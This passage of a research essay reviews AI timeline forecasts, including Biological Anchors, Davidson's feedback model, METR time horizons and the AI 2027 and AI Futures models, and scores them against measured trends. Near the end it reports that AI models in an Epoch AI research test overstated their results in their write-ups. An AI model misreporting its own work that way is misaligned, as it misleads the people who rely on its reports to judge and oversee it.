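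The model gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Davidson adds a feedback loop

Cotra's trends did not account for AI speeding up its own development. Yudkowsky had raised a similar point with Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004, asking why Moore's law would keep its old pace for decades after human-equivalent machines had begun doing the research. Kurzweil replied that the machines' faster research was what would keep it on track.

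In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, put this effect into equations. In his model, people, money and AI systems all contribute to research on chips and algorithms, so it is closer to a causal model than Cotra's. In one equation, every doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so if effort grows 2.4-fold in a year, efficiency grows by 2.4 to the power of 1.25, or about threefold. Once AI can do part of the research, effort grows faster, which produces better AI, which does more of the research.

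The speed of this loop depends on how much more compute it takes to automate the remaining tasks. Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to perform a fifth of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He drew on several kinds of evidence for this figure, including how animal behaviour varies with brain size. He based the total requirement mostly on Cotra's anchors, and his central setting was 10³⁶ FLOP using 2022 algorithms.

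The feedback loop brought the median forward by about ten years, to 2043. It is too early to test the loop, because its main effects come when AI can already do much of the research. In February 2026 Alexander thought that self-improvement had barely begun to matter. But Davidson and Cotra also made assumptions about ordinary growth, and enough time has passed to check those.

### Checking the growth rates

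John Crox carried out this check in 2025 using Epoch AI's estimates of actual growth, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) applies the results to both forecasts. By Alexander's account, Cotra and Davidson assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and hardware prices. Their biggest mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3.

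Alexander describes the distance that AI had to cover as twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020, that leads to 10³⁵, close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The time needed is

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years

at the assumed rate and

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11.7 years

at the observed one. The crossing moves from about 2042 to about 2032, though the requirement has not changed. This is a much simpler calculation than Cotra's. Her model spreads the requirement over many orders of magnitude, slows growth as each trend nears its ceiling, and produces a probability for every year instead of one date.

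The assumed rate may have been lower than 3.6. *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (Crox, 2025) puts growth at about 2.5-fold a year in the original interactive version of Davidson's model, against about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. Multiplying Cotra's three trends for the years after 2025 also gives about 2.5. At that rate, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, which gives 2050, Cotra's published median. The exact match is luck, but it suggests that 3.6 is too high an estimate of her long-run assumption.

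The estimated share of the error that came from algorithms also depends on the choice of figures. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap in growth rates, measured in logarithms, on Alexander's numbers. They account for little more than half on Crox's, because physical compute also grew about twice as fast as Davidson's original settings implied.

### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was so low

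Cotra wrote in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of image-recognition programs. They measured how much compute six successive programs needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. By 2019 the best needed 44 times less compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain in efficiency of about 1.7-fold a year.

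She then used her judgement to lower this rate. She argued that researchers had worked directly on this benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure how efficiently a transformative model trains. Such a model might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement.

In the simple calculation, the unadjusted rate of 1.7 would have reduced the 21.6 years to 18, and the threefold gains that Epoch AI later estimated would have reduced them to 13. So Cotra's adjustment added between three and four years, and using image recognition as a guide to the rest of AI added about five. Faster growth in physical compute explains the remaining year or so.

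Some better evidence existed in 2020, though it was hard to find. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had also found faster progress for some transformers and some systems that learn by trial and error. Six programs are also very few for estimating a slope, as Farmer and Lafond's error formula shows for costs.

Epoch AI's 2022 summary described forecasting growth in affordable compute as relatively straightforward, and estimating how much compute human-level AI would require as tricky. So far, the measurable error is in the forecast of affordable compute. Cotra extrapolated a real trend, but in a different quantity from the one she needed.

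The 10.7 figure is partly an estimate. Researchers can calculate the physical compute in a training run fairly directly, but they must infer algorithmic progress by comparing models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of that progress, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. But if gains from algorithmic progress grow with the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the two factors behind the 10.7 are not independent.

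### Crox also changed the requirement

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch AI's numbers. He omits that Crox also cut the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox's report gives the effect of each change on the date by which AI could automate the whole economy.

| Version of Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
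|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox's headline date of about 2030 is the average of three scenarios, dated 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. With the measured growth rates alone, the model would have given late 2034. That is still much earlier than 2040, but Alexander is too generous when he says correcting the growth rates was enough to produce today's typical forecast.

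Crox calls the first change uncontroversial and the second more debatable. To get the lower requirement, he estimated that the best AI systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. He then used Davidson's estimate that going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes six more orders of magnitude of effective FLOP.

Both the 2.5 percent and the six orders of magnitude are estimates, not measurements. Crox bases the 2.5 percent partly on METR tests in which AI systems matched human researchers who had about four hours for a task, but he admits that the figure is hard to ground empirically. He also says the true share could be 0.25 or 15 percent, which would change the results substantially. In his pessimistic scenario, the share is 1 percent, the gap is eight orders of magnitude, and the requirement rises back to 10³⁵. Crox improved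 on Cotra's brain comparison by starting from what existing AI can do, but most of the estimated gap between that and full automation still comes from theory.

### How the critics did

Yudkowsky objected to the whole method. He argued that when human-level AI arrives depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters had a graph only for available compute. To show why the brain can't supply the other two, he noted that it runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts.

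The comparison is a good argument against treating the brain's consumption as a direct measure of what a machine needs. It is a weaker argument for ignoring compute, because experiments have shown that neural networks reliably improve when trained with more of it. Forecasters can learn something from that relationship even if the brain is little help in predicting where it leads.

Yudkowsky was more clearly right about algorithms. Cotra's sources implied that AI had become about fifty times as efficient since before deep learning, the approach behind modern neural networks. He replied that people should then be able to reproduce any achievement of 2021 with the older methods and fifty times the compute, which he found absurd. Later estimates of faster progress support him. The finding that newer designs gain more at larger scales also supports him, because it means no single multiplier can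 describe their advantage.

Yudkowsky also expected new approaches to AI to make the calculation obsolete. Alexander thinks this has not happened, because progress since 2020 has come mainly from larger data centres and measurable gains in efficiency. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) disagrees and cites *test-time compute*, the practice of letting a model calculate for longer before it answers. It quotes estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with only two to three times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier version had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

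That is good evidence that training compute no longer explains all of the progress. It doesn't settle the dispute, because a defender of Cotra's approach can count test-time compute as another improvement in algorithms. The concept of effective compute is flexible enough to cover almost any advance after the fact. The framework therefore yields a risky prediction only when the forecaster states the rate of algorithmic progress beforehand, as Cotra did.

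Yudkowsky said that Cotra's date was too late, and most forecasters now agree. But he predicted only a direction, which is much easier to get right than a year. He did name a year in 1999, when he wrote that AI would probably transform the world in 2020. The essay attributes that forecast to "a certain teenaged futurist", who is plainly Yudkowsky himself.

Alexander quotes a narrower complaint from the blogger nostalgebraist, who thought that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law would continue. That assumption has mattered little so far. By Crox's figures, companies have raised their spending about 2.5-fold a year, while hardware has become only 35 to 60 percent more cost-effective, so most of the growth in physical compute came from higher spending. Nostalgebraist also said in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image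 recognition and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. That forecast was the weakest number in the model, although he did not say whether it was too high or too low.

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, reworked Cotra's model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) and concluded that transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. According to Alexander, Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress and had two more years of data. Hobbhahn also noticed that Cotra had used single values for important growth rates instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident. For a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, growth of 10.7-fold a year gives a date of 2032, while 2.5-fold gives 2050. A model that allowed for this whole range would have given early dates a higher probability.

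### The requirement is still untested

Cotra's forecast combines growth rates with a set of anchors, which were her main contribution. The table applies the same simple calculation to each anchor, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and ignoring all ceilings.

| Anchor | Crossing at 3.6-fold growth | Crossing at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
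| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Faster growth also brings the anchors' dates closer together, which helps explain why Alexander thinks the choice of anchor hardly affected the result. The later dates are doubtful, however, because growth this fast may not last. Crox expects cost and energy to become serious obstacles around 2030.

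Of Cotra's anchors, only the lifetime anchor can be tested so far. Crox estimates that training the best systems of 2024 with 2020 algorithms would have taken about 10²⁸ FLOP, the anchor's median. AI did not transform the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in 2025, so that requirement was probably too low. Cotra had thought so too, so she gave the anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

Alexander also tries to rule out the shortest horizon. METR's tests show that AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds, and by early 2026 it could almost manage tasks that take a day. He argues that a horizon of seconds can't be enough, because this ability has not produced human-level AI. But METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can complete, whereas Cotra's horizon is how long feedback takes to arrive during training. Developers have trained language models largely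 to predict the next word, with a horizon of about one second. If such models can go on to do a day's work, short horizons look more plausible, and the compute required may be near the low end of Cotra's range.

Cotra herself moved in this direction in 2022, when she brought her median forward to about 2040. Her main reason was that AI might transform the world once it could automate most AI research, even if it couldn't yet do every other job. She also gave more weight to short horizons. These are arguments about what counts as transformative and how hard it is to reach, and no experiment had measured the compute requirement in the meantime. She also reported a clear factual error, a 2020 figure for compute per dollar that was nearly ten times too low, but correcting it brings the forecast forward by only about two years.

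The median of 2050 has not been proven wrong either. Alexander calls it twenty years too late based on other people's current forecasts, not on the arrival of human-level AI. Cotra's model gave a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2031, so its arrival that year would be evidence against the model but would not refute it.

A reader of Cotra's draft compared her framework to a climate model rather than a simple extension of past temperatures. Both combine a theory of how an outcome responds to its drivers with a forecast of those drivers. But Hausfather and colleagues could test the theory in old climate models separately from the forecasts, because scientists measure both temperature and greenhouse gases every year. Human-level AI is a single event, and no comparable measurement will show how much compute it requires until it happens.

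Even then the answer will be rough. If human-level AI arrived in 2030 after ten years of 10.7-fold annual growth, it would have used the equivalent of about 2 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is near the genome anchor. If algorithms had improved fourfold a year instead of threefold, the figure would be 18 times higher, at the medium-horizon anchor. Either figure would be only an upper limit on the compute needed, since better-informed engineers might have managed with less.

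A failure would be easier to recognise. If effective compute keeps growing at its recent rate, it will pass the long-horizon anchor in about 2034, and will then have exceeded the median requirement of every anchor except evolution. If human-level AI still didn't exist by then, Cotra's theory would be in the same position as Moravec's was after 2010.

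## How do current AI timeline models combine trends with theory, and how have they scored?

Biological Anchors based its compute requirement on the brain. Most newer timeline models start from measurements of what AI can already do. Forecasters extend the trend, pick the point on it that counts as the milestone, and add a theory of how much AI will speed up its own development. They can check the trend every few months, but the choice of milestone is a judgement and the theory has had little testing.

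### METR's time horizons

The trend that most of these models extend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks in software engineering and AI research, then gave AI systems the same tasks. The longer a task takes people, the less often AI completes it. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to this decline, of the form

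P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, since P is one half when t equals h.

A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread started by the user tdo. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve gives a 90 percent horizon of nine minutes.

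A horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average but know nothing about the project beforehand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack.

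In the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend. The last column gives the new doubling times as growth per year.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
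| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

A forecaster has to choose one of these rows, and no statistical rule determines which. The new tasks alone made progress since 2023 look about a fifth faster, mostly by lowering the estimated horizons of older models and raising those of newer ones. The estimate fell 57 percent for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55 percent for GPT-5.

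We can already test the choice over a short period. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval of 170 to 729. Doubling every seven months would have given 146 minutes, below the whole interval, while doubling every four months would have given 285. METR had mentioned four months as a possible new rate in 2025, but *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 analysis, notes that only six data points supported it. So extrapolation did well here only if the forecaster trusted a recent speed-up that could easily have been noise.

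The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by about five months. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious because it would change the slope. For example, METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

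METR's data is weakest for long tasks. In January 2026 it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR responded in November with a set of longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that AI is weaker on tasks that need judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Still, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were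 "borderline above the bar" on this work, whereas models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

### Is the task-length curve an S-curve?

Alexander's list of premature predictions of flattening includes a 2026 paper that treated METR's curve as an S-curve. METR had considered a logistic trend and rejected it because the data showed no sign of slowing. METR also raised the problem that forecasters can't reliably estimate a ceiling from early data, which Sandberg and colleagues describe.

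The next result, for Opus 4.6, went against the S-curve. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* concludes that this seems to invalidate a recent argument against exponential growth, but warns that the estimate is noisy. The 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the lower end was barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. One such result could not settle the question, but METR's suite then ran out of tasks hard enough for the best models, and in its November update METR still found exponential growth on checkable work. An S-curve that levelled off at a few hours no longer fits, though one with a much higher ceiling is still possible and can't yet be distinguished from an exponential.

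The test can also create a false S-curve. No model can score above 100%, so scores on any fixed set of tasks must eventually level off, even if the models keep improving.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth from GPT-4, at under four minutes, to the models of early 2025 was therefore easier to achieve.

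If ability had grown steadily, the horizon's growth should have slowed once models got past 30 minutes. Instead, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months. Either ability was improving faster by then, or the estimates for long tasks are too high.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and doesn't use human working time. It estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, so that models that took different tests can be compared on one scale. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 then reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was ahead of the earlier trend and five points above the previous best. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied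 the record a week later, so the jump is less likely to be a fluke in one company's model.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real, ordinary office work from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both subjects, so it is easy to train AI on them with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without outside tools, but that record was too short to rule it out.

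*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection to all such curves. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that one point on an index, or one doubling of a horizon, is always the same amount of ability. Without such a scale, a claim that AI ability is accelerating or hitting a wall may be true on one measure and false on another. The choice of scale also affects forecasts, because a straight line on one scale is curved on another, so extending a straight line on each gives different dates for a distant milestone. The choice matters less over a year or two, when most reasonable scales give similar results.

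Trends can also accelerate with little warning. OpenAI published the *log-perplexity* of 13 of its models on the company's own code. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and then, after February 2026, by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Over the nine months after the break, the old trend would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the new trend gives about 0.12.

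### AI 2027 and the curve that reaches infinity

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development during 2027. Its timeline model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that would help a company as much as having thirty times as many programmers, each as good as its best one and thirty times faster.

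The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's 80 percent horizon from a starting point of 15 minutes. One version used a doubling time of about 4.5 months. In another version, which got roughly 40 percent of the probability, every doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

T · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

where T is the length of the first doubling. However large n becomes, the total never exceeds 10T, or 45 months. The table shows the wait for the lowest and highest requirements that the forecasters used, counting 2,000 working hours to a year and leaving out any speed-up from AI research.

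| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| Any finite length | No limit on the wait | Under 45 months |

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym criticised this curve, mainly because the forecasters had assumed the 10 percent instead of inferring it from data. They also gave it no range of uncertainty, although it was one of the most important numbers in the model. With this curve, the starting point and the requirement hardly affect the answer. An AI model that began with a horizon of one second would still pass any finite requirement within 45 months.

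He then fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points. Both had three parameters and grew faster than an exponential, and they fitted about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of a few months. The data were therefore not enough to determine the curve's shape, so the forecasters needed a theory for it.

One of the forecasters' arguments was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require less additional skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The critic doubted this because long projects offer far fewer examples to train on. The forecasters also argued that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite horizon, though they had conceded that METR's measure might never reach infinity. They agreed to drop a third argument, about the shrinking gap between training a model and releasing it, after the critic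 pointed out that it implied slower growth.

The critic also applied the research speed-up formula to past years. It implied that AI progress was already about two thirds faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had made progress between 3 and 30 percent faster. The version called "exponential" also included this speed-up, so it grew faster than exponentially.

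The second method, which the forecasters preferred, started from the date when AI would match the best people on a set of research engineering tasks. They fitted a logistic curve to past scores, but the simulations used dates they chose by judgement. The critic first wrote that the published account left this out, then corrected himself because a table listed the figures.

The forecasters paid him a $500 bounty and accepted several corrections, but not his conclusion. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that no one had built a better model. Their reply is partly fair, since rejecting a model doesn't show that its date is wrong. But he mainly questioned how much support the model added to a view its builders already held, and the lack of a better model doesn't increase that support.

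### The AI Futures Model

The same group replaced the model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages.

The first ends with the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The group starts from METR's trend and guesses what horizon such a system would need. Three working years is almost 14 doublings from GPT-5's 25 minutes, so the trend alone would get there in early 2030 if each doubling takes four months and in late 2033 if each takes seven. The model then allows for slower growth in compute, staff and money, which would delay the milestone. It also allows for AI speeding up research and for long horizons being easier to extend than short ones, either of which would bring it forward. Thousands of simulations with different settings turn these guesses into probabilities.

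The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all AI research without people. Besides coding ability, this requires what the group calls research taste, or skill in choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. How long this stage takes depends on how good the AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how fast that taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research when experiments still have to wait for computers.

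In the third stage, AI improves itself until it is far better than the best people at nearly everything. The speed depends on b, the time one doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a year, all later doublings together take under two and a half years, by the same arithmetic as the *AI 2027* curve. If b is 1.2, the fifth doubling alone takes two years. The group's median b, counting only improvements in research taste, was 1.2, but b fell below 1 in 38 percent of simulations. The results depend heavily on how quickly taste improves, but the group had only thin evidence for that rate, which it estimated from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other skills.

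Under Eli Lifland's settings, the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had. The group broke down the five-year delay between the old faster-than-exponential version and the new one. About one year came from new parameter estimates, another from slower assumed growth in compute and staff, and another from treating experiments as a limit on research. The other two came from a smaller research speed-up before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored that discoveries get harder to find, and partly because of a bug. The group says these repairs moved its forecast more than the new evidence did, so most of the change in the date came from the theory rather than the trend.

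But the model kept the faster-than-exponential curve, the assumption that drew the most criticism in 2025, which the group defends on theoretical grounds. With Daniel Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, a plain exponential would have delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. That is a larger change than most of the corrections made.

Neither forecaster simply adopted the model's forecast. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, with a 10 percent chance by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance of a date after 2085. Kokotajlo's intuition was that the milestone had to be less than five years away, but he thought this was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model's slower forecast. He didn't trust the model very much, but he trusted no other single method more.

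The group's "best guess" is that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better historical record than intuition alone. Mullins's hit rates and the cost hindcasts for energy support this, though both are narrow evidence. The group also praises the record of brain-based compute forecasts, citing Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, but the evidence for this is weaker. Moravec's date of 2010 failed, and the other two dates have not yet arrived. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has since 2001 given even odds of human-level AI by 2028.

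### A year of revisions

The group has published new forecasts every few months since then. The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2028 in the model, 2030 for Lifland |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 for Kokotajlo, mid-2032 for Lifland |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo |
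| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 for Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 for the whole group |

In April the AI Futures Project adopted METR's new tasks and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also revised his judgement of what the trend means. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. That cut alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

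In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses", because it isn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. In the earlier version, revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year passes $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They extrapolate uplift minus one, because an AI that makes no difference has an uplift of one.

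The November revision followed a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive distribution had given this speedup a chance of under 4 percent.

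They then extended several trends without modelling any further speed-up. A line through recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. They also kept only the AI Futures Model simulations that matched the 1.7, which moved the model's median to February 2027. This last method is unreliable because the model had given that result less than a 4 percent chance, so it may be wrong in ways that the surviving simulations share. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason for the mismatch but could not reach a strong conclusion. The estimate of 1.7 is also uncertain, since the same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range.

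### How the forecasts have scored

None of the milestones has a final score, but some intermediate steps do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measured quantity had moved by the end of 2025 relative to the scenario's forecast, and found that progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

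A pace of 65 percent means AI took about nine months to make the progress forecast for six. If that pace had continued, the events the scenario set in 2027 would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. The figure depends somewhat on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58 and 66 percent when they averaged over categories, but a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent when they counted every prediction separately. They were also grading their own work, though the result was unfavorable.

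In August 2025 a commenter in tdo's thread noted that *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85 percent on the programming test SWE-bench by the end of that month. The best model was at 75 percent, up from about 64 when the scenario came out, so AI had made roughly half the predicted gain. Another commenter observed that the scenario's graph showed an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Lifland later confirmed that the graph was only an illustration, not an output of the timeline model.

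AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also thought very fast progress plausible in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he wrote that this might have produced an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He estimated that the horizon was doubling every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. The expansion of reinforcement learning did steepen the trend that year, but only moderately.

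In 2026, by contrast, forecasts were too conservative. On 14 January Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. She started from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon and assumed growth slightly faster than the long-run rate. By early March Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. A four-month doubling time would have given about 50 hours by the end of December. The original test could not confirm a horizon that long, so it may never be possible to score her forecast cleanly on the measure she used.

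Theories that predicted a slowdown have not done well so far either. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two, because reinforcement learning could not keep growing so fast once it used most of the training compute. *METR Time Horizons* gave the same reason for expecting a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026, METR's results on checkable tasks had not shown the slowdown, though the forecasts cover another year.

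Surveys are harder to score because most of their dates are far away. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. These descriptions mean nearly the same thing, but the answers were 69 years apart, so at least one of them is weak evidence of what the respondents knew. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a combined estimate from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030, which is also still ahead.

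All of these scores cover very short periods. Greenblatt's scenario had months to come true, Cotra's forecast ran for less than a year, and the graded part of *AI 2027* covered about nine months. The August forecast that the METR report overturned was less than three months old. Errors grow with how far ahead a forecast looks, as they did in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, so a good score at nine months is little evidence about dates three or more years away. The errors also changed direction between 2025 and 2026. Many of the forecasts used the same METR trend, so they are not independent tests.

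Forecasts of measured horizons may also be accurate without describing what AI does at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside the two companies. At 80 percent success, horizons inferred from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Horizons on the original *AI 2027* path were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI would reach a given level of real work five doublings later than forecast, or about 20 months later if each doubling takes four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would lengthen the delay, but his evidence for OpenAI covers only June to October.

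### Can AI invent a better training method?

Models like AI Futures depend on AI making research faster, and the best recent evidence on that is mixed. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That figure measures the gain over an older model, not over working without AI. The study was also a pilot on a single task with an obvious measure of success.

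Epoch AI tested something closer to research taste in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of the ability to invent.

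The two tests are compatible, because Fable 5 could nearly halve the time people needed for a well-defined job and still fail almost completely at finding a new idea. In the AI Futures Model, the first ability belongs mainly to the coding stage and the second to the stage after it. A company can make faster progress with the first alone, as METR estimates Anthropic has, but a forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 depends on the second improving very quickly. One human method and two models are too few to measure how fast the second is improving, but the test is evidence against assuming that AI will become skilled at inventing methods at the same time as it becomes skilled at coding.

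## How much weight should a timeline built on compute trends get?

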